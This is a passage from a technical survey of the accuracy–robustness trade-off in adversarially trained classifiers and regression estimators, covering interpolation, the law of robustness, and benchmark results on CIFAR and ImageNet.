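*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Robustness requires only as many labels as clean accuracy does, and the rest of the sample can be unlabelled. The ordinary classifier labels the remaining points and gets some wrong, but these mistakes only shrink the signal in the average by a constant factor, while the noise continues to average out. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains the benefit by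 splitting adversarial risk in a similar way to TRADES, where the part that measures whether predictions are stable requires no labels.

Both teams that tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 added 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection. Later work used generated images. The table gives the 2020 results at an attack radius of 8/255.

| Training method | Extra unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
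|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Carmon and colleagues had reported 89.7% clean accuracy for the TRADES version, and 62.5% robust accuracy under a stronger attack. The extra images improved both, which is evidence that part of the gap came from a shortage of data. But they also helped ordinary training. Among methods that used the same images, the clean accuracy gap fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES, so more than half of each gap remained.

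Most of the benefit comes from the new inputs rather than their labels. On SVHN, at a radius of 4/255, adding 531,000 images without labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% and clean accuracy from 94.7% to 97.1%. Using the true labels raised them only slightly more, to 86.4% and 97.5%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) likewise found that unlabelled data gave over 95% of the improvement that came from the same number of labelled examples.

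### When more data lowers clean accuracy

Adversarial training can become less accurate as the sample grows if the attack is strong enough. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) shows this for Gaussian classes and a linear loss, which is the negative product of the rule's score and the label. In its one-dimensional example, the feature has mean equal to the label $y$ and standard deviation 2. The rule multiplies the feature by a weight between −1 and 1, and the best weight on clean data is 1.

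In adversarial training, the weight depends on the sample average of $yx$. If the average is within $r$ of zero, the attack would cancel any gain from the feature, so the weight is zero. Otherwise the weight is 1 or −1, matching the average's sign. The formula for a Gaussian average then gives the expected clean reward as a share of the best possible.

| Sample size $n$ | Ordinary training | Adversarial, $r = 0.9$ | Adversarial, $r = 1.2$ |
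|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| 4 | 68% | 51% | 41% |
| 25 | 99% | 60% | 31% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 16% |
| 400 | 100% | 84% | 2% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 98% | 0% |

At $r = 1.2$ the attack is stronger than the feature, so the most robust rule doesn't use the feature. In a small sample the feature sometimes looks stronger than it is, so training keeps it by mistake, which raises clean accuracy. More data corrects this mistake, and clean accuracy falls. The decline therefore comes from a conflict between robustness and accuracy in the population, which the small sample had partly hidden.

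At $r = 0.9$, more data always improves the adversarially trained rule, but the gap between it and the ordinarily trained rule widens from 3 points to 39 before it closes. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that the gap can widen this way for both Gaussian and Bernoulli features.

Min and colleagues also claim that for radii just below the mean, the clean loss of adversarial training falls, rises and then falls again as the sample grows. This does not follow from the training problem they define. If $r$ is below the mean, a larger sample makes the average more likely to exceed $r$ and less likely to fall below $-r$, so the expected clean loss can only fall. The pattern does appear if training reverses the sign of a weight that it should set to zero, but reversing the sign gives a worse adversarial training loss. The finding that more data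 eventually hurts holds for any radius above the mean. Min and colleagues prove a similar result about strong attacks for a two-dimensional problem, using the error rate as the measure of performance.

### Gaps that remain as the sample grows

With the dimension fixed, the Gaussian gap closes at a sample size of order $r^2\sqrt d$, and the staircase gap closes once the sample covers every stair. The gaps can persist if the dimension or the number of stairs grows with the sample size $n$. Raghunathan and colleagues construct a case in which the number of stairs grows in proportion to $n$, and the ratio of the robust estimator's clean risk to the ordinary estimator's grows at least as fast as the square of the number of stairs.

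More data does not remove a conflict that exists in the population, such as the one in Kumano's Gaussian classes with unequal variances. In regression over smooth functions, only the sample-size term of the minimax risk goes to zero as the sample grows. More data can also reduce the robustness of estimators that fit noisy responses exactly.

The distribution of photographs is unknown, so the question is open for them. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because people still recognise slightly altered images, so a rule that is both accurate and robust must exist. This shows that a robust rule can be as accurate as a person, but a network might gain further accuracy from faint patterns that people do not notice and an adversary can erase, like the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. Part of the gap would then remain.

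## Estimators that fit noisy data exactly

Large neural networks often fit their training responses exactly, noise included, and still predict well on new inputs. Statisticians have found estimators that also fit the data exactly, called interpolating estimators, that attain the best possible clean rate over smooth functions. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove that no such estimator also attains the best adversarial rate, except at very small attack radii. Their piecewise polynomial estimator, which does not interpolate, attains both rates, so the loss of robustness comes from requiring an exact fit and is not a rate conflict in the sense used so far.

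### Spikes at the training points

The simplest way to build an accurate interpolating estimator is to take an estimate with optimal clean risk and change its value at each training input to the response observed there. A new random input almost surely differs from every training input, so the clean risk stays the same. The resulting estimate is discontinuous, but a continuous version can match the observed response at each training input and return to the original estimate within a tiny distance. Peng and Yang show that this version keeps the optimal clean rate if that distance shrinks fast enough as the sample grows.

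Local averaging can produce such spikes without explicit editing, but the kernel must be singular, meaning that a training point's weight goes to infinity as the input approaches it. One kernel that Peng and Yang use gives a training point the weight $|u|^{-0.2}(1-|u|)^2$, where $u$ is its distance from the input divided by the bandwidth. If the window contains 20 other points, their weights average about 0.5 and add up to about 10. A single training point outweighs the other 20 combined only if $|u|^{-0.2}$ exceeds 10, which requires the input to be within a hundred-thousandth of the bandwidth from it, and almost everywhere else the prediction is an ordinary average.

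Random inputs rarely land on a spike, but an adversary can move an input onto one if a training point lies within the attack radius $r$. The prediction then equals that point's response, and its noise no longer averages out with the noise in other responses. If the inputs fill the unit cube, the expected number of training points within that radius is of order $nr^d$.

### The price of an exact fit

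Peng and Yang consider every estimator that passes within a tolerance $\delta$ of each training response, so $\delta = 0$ means an exact fit. Over the Hölder class with Gaussian noise, the minimax adversarial risk of these estimators is of order

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} + \int_{[0,1]^d} \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\bigl(|\xi_i|-\delta\bigr)_+^2\,dx ,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. The first two terms are the minimax rate without the interpolation constraint. The third is the price of the close fit. At each input $x$ it takes the largest noise among the training points within reach, less the tolerance.

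To prove the lower bound for this third term, suppose the true function is zero everywhere, so every response is pure noise. An estimate within $\delta$ of the response $\xi_i$ must have absolute value at least $|\xi_i| - \delta$ at $X_i$. The adversary moves the input to the noisiest training point in reach, where the squared error is at least the quantity in the formula. This argument doesn't depend on how the estimator behaves between the training points. An estimate with sufficiently narrow spikes has no larger risk, up to a constant factor.

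The size of the third term depends on the tolerance.

| Interpolation regime | Tolerance $\delta$ | Effect on the adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | at least a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$ | none |
| Moderate | between a constant and $(\log n)^t$ with $t < 1/2$ | adds at least $\rho_n\min(nr^d, 1)$, where $\rho_n$ falls more slowly than any power of $n$ |
| High | at most a constant multiple of the noise standard deviation $\sigma$ | adds order $nr^d$ while that is small, and at least a constant once $nr^d$ reaches order 1 |

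The low regime hardly counts as interpolation. The largest of $n$ Gaussian noise terms is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, or $3.7\sigma$ for a thousand observations, and the tolerance that works at every attack radius is larger than this. An ordinary smooth estimate close to the truth already passes within this tolerance of every response, which explains why the constraint does no harm.

Much smaller attacks matter in the high regime. With $\beta = d = 1$, a thousand observations and constants of 1, an attack starts to affect the rate of an unconstrained estimator at a radius of 0.1. For an estimator that fits the data closely, the rate is affected from a radius of $n^{-5/3}$, or 0.00001. At a radius of 0.001, $nr^d$ equals 1 and the close-fitting estimator's worst-case risk no longer goes to zero.

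Once $nr^d$ exceeds a multiple of $\log n$, the risk is of order $\log(nr^d)$ and grows without limit, because the adversary can choose the largest of a growing number of noise terms. Always predicting zero then has lower risk, since the true function is bounded.

### More data, more spikes

If the attack radius stays fixed, each additional observation adds another spike for the adversary to exploit. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. The table shows the effect for an exact fit to Gaussian noise, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and $r = 0.001$. The last column gives the minimax clean rate for a Lipschitz function with the constant set to 1.

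| Sample size | Average number of training points within reach | Third term, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Clean rate $n^{-2/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 0.002 |

More data therefore improves accuracy on clean inputs and worsens it under attack. In the earlier case, adversarial training became less accurate as the sample grew because the larger sample revealed a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the population. Here the population need not contain one, since a constant true function, for example, has no error with or without an attack.

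Peng and Yang also ran simulations with inputs drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 and noise of variance 0.5. They chose bandwidths on separate clean data and repeated each setting 100 times. The table gives the median squared error against the true function $x^3 - x$ with 80 training points.

| Estimator | No attack | $r = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, changed at training points to within 0.91 of each response | 0.072 | 0.203 |
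| The same, changed to within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel interpolator | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights that fit exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three estimators differ only at the training inputs, so their clean errors are identical, but their errors under attack differ by a factor of three. The singular-kernel interpolator is almost as accurate as local polynomial regression on clean inputs, but its error under attack is five times as large.

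The size of this gap agrees with the theory. An adversary with a radius of 0.05 can reach two training points on average, which makes the third term about 0.73 for an exact fit. The measured difference between the singular-kernel and local polynomial estimators is 0.67. The network's error is larger than the third term explains because the network also predicts poorly between the training points, as its clean error shows.

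For another true function, $x + \cos(3x)$, and $r = 0.1$, increasing the sample size from 80 to 300 reduced the error of local polynomial regression from 0.191 to 0.121 but increased the singular-kernel interpolator's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

### Does this explain fragile deep networks?

Peng and Yang conclude that deep networks which interpolate their training data cannot be robust, whatever their architecture. Their theorem implies this under its assumptions for networks that fit the data closely enough, but two of those assumptions make it a poor explanation for the fragility of image classifiers.

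The first is label noise of a fixed size. The third term for an exact fit is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so it vanishes if the responses are noiseless. Interpolation can then be harmless. For example, the distance-based classifier for separated classes labels every training point correctly and is perfectly robust.

The second is that the dimension $d$ stays fixed while the sample grows. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $r$ can reach a share $(2r)^d$ of the cube. With ten coordinates and $r = 0.05$, it takes ten billion observations to have an average of one training point within reach. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each. If they were spread evenly over the cube, the expected number within the usual attack radius of 8/255 would be about $10^{-3689}$.

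Real images occupy a much smaller region, so this figure exaggerates how isolated they are. But the distances that Yang and colleagues measured also suggest that real images are isolated. An adversary cannot move any CIFAR-10 test image onto a training image with a different label, so attacks that succeed on these images must work in some other way.

Peng and Yang observe that higher dimensions make robustness easier for interpolating estimators, because the training points lie further apart. They trained a network on data from 300 cars to predict fuel consumption, with inputs rescaled to between 0 and 1. With two inputs, the clean test error rose from 0.595 after 30 passes through the data to 0.681 after 1,000, while the error under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. With seven inputs, the increase under attack was less pronounced. This fits the theory, although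 the extra inputs also made the predictions more accurate, and the errors after 1,000 passes varied widely between repetitions.

### Linear rules that hide the noise

An interpolating estimator can still be fragile in high dimensions if fitting the noise affects its predictions far from the training points, as it does for linear rules. When there are more coefficients than observations, many linear rules fit the data exactly, including the minimum-norm (or ridgeless) rule.

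Suppose the response depends on one input of variance 1, with a coefficient of 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.5. Another million inputs are irrelevant and have variance 0.000001 each. With a thousand observations, the minimum-norm rule estimates the relevant coefficient well and uses the irrelevant inputs to fit the noise. The vector of their coefficients has length about 16. These coefficients barely affect predictions on clean data because the irrelevant inputs vary so little, and the total clean risk is about 0.0005.

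A Euclidean attack of radius 0.1 can move all the irrelevant inputs in the direction of their coefficients. This changes the prediction by about 1.6 and gives an adversarial squared risk of about 2.5, compared with 0.01 for the true coefficients and 1 for always predicting zero. With four times as many observations, the estimator has to fit four times as much squared noise, and this risk rises to about 10.

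No other linear interpolating rule does better here, because each has a coefficient vector at least as long. A nonlinear rule can do better by matching the accurate rule, which uses only the relevant input, everywhere except at the training points. The irrelevant inputs keep any two observations about 1.4 apart, so an attack of radius 0.1 almost never reaches a training point. In high dimensions, then, robustness depends on how an estimator fits the noise.

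Results on linear interpolation agree with this example. According to Hou and colleagues, Donhauser and colleagues (2021) found that interpolating regression is vulnerable in high dimensions even without noise. Peng and Yang report that the same work also showed that the ridgeless rule has a higher adversarial risk than regularised rules. They also report that Hao and Zhang (2024) showed that the ridgeless rule's adversarial risk can diverge in settings where its clean risk converges to the minimum. These results concern specific estimators and data distributions, so they do not show that every interpolating estimator fails.

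### The law of robustness

How large must a neural network be to fit noisy data without becoming steep? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a lower bound. Let a network have $p$ parameters, and suppose its mean squared training error is below the noise variance $\sigma^2$ by a margin $\gamma$. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

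$$\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Fitting $n$ numbers exactly usually takes about $n$ parameters. Fitting them with a bounded Lipschitz constant takes about $nd$.

For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, the square root is 28 with one parameter per image and falls to 1 only at 47 million parameters. If the network size stays fixed, the bound grows like $\sqrt n$, so more data again makes an interpolating rule steeper.

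The main assumption is isoperimetry, which means that a Lipschitz function of the input is nearly constant over most of the distribution. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ must deviate from its mean by at least $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$, for some constant $c$. Gaussian inputs with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate satisfy this with $c = 1$. If $d = 1{,}000$ and $L = 1$, a deviation of at least 0.2 has probability below one in a hundred million. A function with $L = 10$ could easily deviate that much.

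The argument is simplest for random labels of 1 and −1:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$. By isoperimetry, it cannot equal 1 on a sizeable share of inputs and −1 on another. One of the two values has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, ignoring constants.
2. About half the training points need the rare value, so the probability that this function fits all $n$ points is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
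3. A class with $p$ bounded parameters behaves like a finite set of about $e^p$ functions, up to logarithms in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$.
4. This is negligible unless $p$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound above.

The third step requires the weights to be bounded by a polynomial in $n$ and $d$. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unbounded weights for which the law fails. The law also requires noise, because without it a smooth true function would fit the data exactly. Nor does the law apply to a network whose training stops once its error reaches the noise level.

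### What a small Lipschitz constant leaves open

The law describes a trade-off between a network's size and its smoothness when the network fits the noise. It does not show that clean and adversarial risk conflict, and a network with $nd$ parameters may still be fragile.

Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters are enough to fit every response exactly with a bounded Lipschitz constant. They place a smooth bump at each training point, with height equal to the response there. In high dimensions the points lie so far apart that the bumps do not overlap. The resulting function is useless for prediction because it is close to zero at almost every new input.

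The Lipschitz constant measures an estimator's steepest slope anywhere, so a large constant does not prove that the estimator is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Bubeck and Sellke note that an interpolating function can have an exponentially small average squared gradient. Its steep regions may then be too rare, or too far from typical inputs, for an adversary to use.

They also compare the law with experiments, but stress that the comparison is speculative. They replace the number of pixels with an effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. For MNIST, an effective dimension between 15 and 150 implies one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped to about 90% near 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% near three million.

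For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke predicted that robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when the largest robustly trained ones had up to a billion. The prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody has measured reliably. They assumed a value in the thousands, but they also cite an estimate of about 40, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters, within the range already in use.

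### Extensions of the law

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption of isoperimetry and proves two lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant for any distribution on a bounded region. One is of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for networks with $p$ parameters, and the other is of order $n^{1/d}$ for any interpolating function. The second bound arises because neighbouring training points lie about $n^{-1/d}$ apart and noise makes their responses differ, so a function that fits both must be steep. This distance is also the radius at which Peng and Yang's $nr^d$ reaches 1. The value of $n^{1/d}$ is 100 with two inputs and 10,000 observations, but only 1.01 with 784 inputs and 60,000 observations, so the bound gives almost no information about images.

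Bubeck and Sellke's result requires a limit on the weights, which the original conjecture for two-layer networks did not. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes this limit for piecewise linear activations, including ReLU. It shows that a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units that fits the data below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Each unit contributes a crease to the function, and creases in different places cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can change slope by at most $2L$ at a crease, which bounds each unit's contribution even if the weights are very large. The argument does not carry over directly to smooth activations.

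*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) covers inputs with heavier tails, mixtures of unlike groups, predictions with several components, and observations that depend on one another over time. The rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ holds in each case, although some cases require larger samples, and the bound for $K$ components can be weaker by a factor of $\sqrt K$.

Peter also describes a classification version by von Berg and colleagues (2026). It is closer to adversarial risk because it concerns the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a classifier that fits all $n$ training labels and comes from a set of $e^p$ classifiers, with $p \ge n$, this distance is at most of order $p/(n\sqrt d)$. The bound stops being restrictive when $p$ reaches about $n\sqrt d$, well before $nd$.

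Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to performance under attack on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove one connection. If a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has mean squared training error $\hat R_0$, its adversarial risk against noisy responses exceeds its training loss under attack by at least

$$\sigma^2 - \bigl(\sqrt{\hat R_0} + Lr\bigr)^2 .$$

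For an exact fit with $\sigma = 0.5$, $L = 1$ and $r = 0.2$, the training loss under attack is at most 0.04 and the adversarial risk is at least 0.25. A low training loss under attack is therefore no evidence of robustness when a network has fitted the noise. But the 0.25 is the noise variance, which no predictor can avoid, so the inequality does not show that the function predicts the truth badly under attack. It also gives no positive bound for functions with $Lr \ge \sigma$.

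### Wide networks and the time to stop training

The law doesn't account for which of the functions a network can represent will result from training. Hou and colleagues study this for extremely wide networks trained on clean data. As the width goes to infinity, training by small gradient steps becomes equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, the functions this kernel can represent form a Sobolev space of smoothness $(d+1)/2$.

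Training fits the broad features of the data first and the noise later, so the stopping time acts like the penalty in ridge regression. Hou and colleagues prove that if the true function has Sobolev smoothness $s > d/2$, stopping at a time of order

$$t^* = n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$$

gives the minimax adversarial rate. The stopping time does not depend on the attack radius, so the same network also attains the best clean rate. As with Peng and Yang's piecewise estimator, accuracy and robustness do not conflict in rate, and here ordinary training is enough.

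If training continues, the network approaches the interpolating function with the smallest norm in the Sobolev space. Hou and colleagues prove that this function's adversarial risk is at least of order $\log(nr^d)$ when $nr^d$ goes to infinity, and that the same bound holds for the network at any training time beyond $n^{1+6/d}$. The time needed depends on the closest pair of training inputs. These are nearly identical under the kernel, so training takes longest to fit different values at them. With 400 observations, five inputs, $s = 3$ and constants of 1, the recommended stopping time is about 26, and the lower bound applies after about 530,000. The theorems do not establish what happens between those times.

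An interpolating estimator can be accurate on clean inputs and still fail this way. Haas and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding a narrow spike to the kernel makes the interpolating function's clean risk go to zero when the true function is smooth. Hou and colleagues prove that the same interpolating function's adversarial risk still diverges.

Their experiments used simulated datasets with one and five inputs and a diabetes dataset with ten, at attack radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. In all three datasets, the adversarial risk first fell with training time and then rose. It rose drastically with one input and levelled off at a high value in the other two. The theorem can explain only the rise with one input. With 400 observations, five inputs and a radius of 0.05, $nr^d$ is about 0.0001, so an adversary almost never reaches a training point. The rise in the other two datasets must come from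 other effects of overfitting, which also increased the error without an attack.

Hou and colleagues also tried to repair the overfitted predictor by evaluating it at randomly perturbed copies of each input, discarding extreme predictions, and averaging the rest. This kept the risk stable on the dataset with one input variable but worked poorly on the other two.

Width has a different effect when training includes the attack. Hassani and Javanmard (2024) study random-features regression, which trains only the output weights of a two-layer network and leaves its random hidden weights fixed. According to Peng and Yang's summary, networks with more parameters than the data require achieve the lowest clean risk, but under stronger attacks they no longer achieve the lowest adversarial risk. Hassani and Javanmard call this a curse of overparameterisation.

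This does not contradict the law of robustness. The law gives a minimum size for networks whose training error is below the noise level, and Peng and Yang point out that these adversarially trained networks do not interpolate. The law also does not guarantee that a network of the minimum size will be robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which random-features models trained on clean data remain fragile at every width, while certain NTK models have the smoothness that the law permits once they have about $nd$ parameters.

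## Measured clean and robust accuracy of image classifiers

Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so researchers cannot calculate how accurate and robust an image classifier could be and must rely on test scores. Clean accuracy is easy to measure, but measuring robust accuracy requires searching for the worst point within the attack radius of each test image.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

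Most researchers now search for adversarial changes to an image with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*). An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two use projected gradient descent, one to raise the usual training loss and the other to push the image towards particular wrong labels. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

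RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares classifiers under AutoAttack at fixed $\ell_\infty$ radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, clean and robust accuracy can come from different samples. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust models, measures clean accuracy on 50,000 validation images and robust accuracy on 5,000.

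Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a classifier that withstands one attack on an image may still fail under another. Carmon and colleagues reported 62.5% for their CIFAR-10 network in 2019, and AutoAttack later lowered this to 59.5%.

AutoAttack can miss weaknesses, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, including adaptive attacks, which testers design for a specific defence. AutoAttack missed weaknesses in MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features.

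| Network | Robust accuracy before MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three apparent improvements disappeared under the stronger attack. A 2020 defence with an unusual activation function fell further, from 18.5% to 7.4%.

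Some training methods make it possible to prove that no attack within the radius can succeed on particular images, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One network on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy on the test images lies between the two. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### The best current scores

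The table combines CIFAR scores from RobustBench, as of April 2026, with ImageNet results from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model on public leaderboards, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). In the names of wide residual networks, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

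| Dataset and radius | Robust model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | about 365 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 267 million | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | 91.00% |

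The ImageNet scores come from a random sample of 1,000 images, so the robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues trained a larger network, a transformer with about a billion parameters, on more than a billion images from the web. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy at the same radius, 11.4 points above the previous record. The newest robust models in Bunzel's comparison also date from 2024, so these leaderboards may lag behind current research.

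The gaps to the best ordinary models are 6, 21 and 11 points, but they overstate the accuracy lost to robustness because the ordinary models also differ in architecture and training data. The best ordinary ImageNet model, CoCa, for example, was trained on very large collections of images and text outside ImageNet. Bunzel therefore also compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture. Where an exact match exists, the average loss of clean accuracy is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For Euclidean attacks of radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it is 4.0 points.

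These averages include models from as early as 2018, and newer methods have overtaken many of them. However, many of the ImageNet baselines use an old training recipe, which makes the loss of clean accuracy look smaller. The averages therefore describe the published models and don't measure how much clean accuracy a robust model must lose.

### TRADES and the weight on stability

On CIFAR-10, the best clean and robust accuracies have risen together. The scores below come from RobustBench, at a radius of 8/255 or slightly less.

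| Method and year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Robust self-training, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
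| Better diffusion models, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

TRADES gained nine points of robust accuracy over the first adversarially trained network and lost two points of clean accuracy. Its training objective separates the two goals. If $q_x$ is the network's vector of predicted probabilities at $x$, TRADES minimises

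$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl[\,\ell(q_{X_i},Y_i) \;+\; w\max_{\|x'-X_i\|_\infty\le r} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_{X_i}\,\|\,q_{x'}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the prediction within the attack radius, whether or not the prediction is correct. Setting the weight $w$ to 0 gives ordinary training, while a very large $w$ pushes the network towards constant predictions.

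Suppose there are two classes, and network A gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 at the worst nearby point. Network B gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Adversarial training uses only the loss on the attacked image, which is the same for both networks. The clean losses are 0.11 for A and 0.36 for B, and the stability penalties are 0.23 and 0.02. With $w = 0.5$, the TRADES totals are 0.22 and 0.37, so A has the lower loss. With $w = 5$, they are 1.24 and 0.46, so B has the lower loss, because its smaller stability penalty outweighs its lower confidence on the clean image.

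### Generated training images

The later improvements came largely from computer-generated images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. The generator learns from CIFAR-10 itself, so it adds no new photographs. Its images serve much the same purpose as the extra images in robust self-training.

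Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much such images help. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using TRADES with $w = 5$ and generators of differing quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss on attacked test images, of which the simplest is

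$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E .$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $a$, $b$ and $E$ are fitted constants. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Better images lower both $B$ and $E$.

The formulas implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for its training set. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million parameters. Their clean accuracy was almost the same, at 93.11% and 93.25% respectively.

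The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The record network used a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates the fitted curve to almost a billion times more computation. It also assumes wide residual networks and the same training method, so the plateau may be a limit of that method rather than of all classifiers.

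### Can people still recognise the attacked images?

Bartoldson and colleagues then looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions correctly about 64% of the time. If they would also have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

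They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that people could no longer reliably recognise the original object. In 39% of these, most people and the network chose the same wrong class. In the rest, no object was clear. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The attacks targeted the network, so the human figure is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. An adversary who could target a person might cause more errors. The attacks also don't explain all of the human error, since the same three people misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions of these images.

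Still, invalid images make up 7% of the test set, and they weaken two assumptions from earlier sections. Pang and colleagues assumed that the true label never changes within the attack radius. Raghunathan and colleagues assumed that people recognise altered images, and argued from this that a rule both accurate and robust must exist. If the true label means what people see, neither assumption holds for every image at 8/255. AutoAttack scores each prediction against the original label, so it counts an error even when people agree with the network.

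However, robust networks do not necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on the images designed for its pairs. The average across classifiers had to be near 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair could match each answer.

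The better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images are artificial and were chosen to cause disagreement, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

### Combining a standard and a robust classifier

Instead of training one network for both goals, a user can combine two. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* mixes the predicted probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one. With a weight $m$ on the robust network, the combined prediction is

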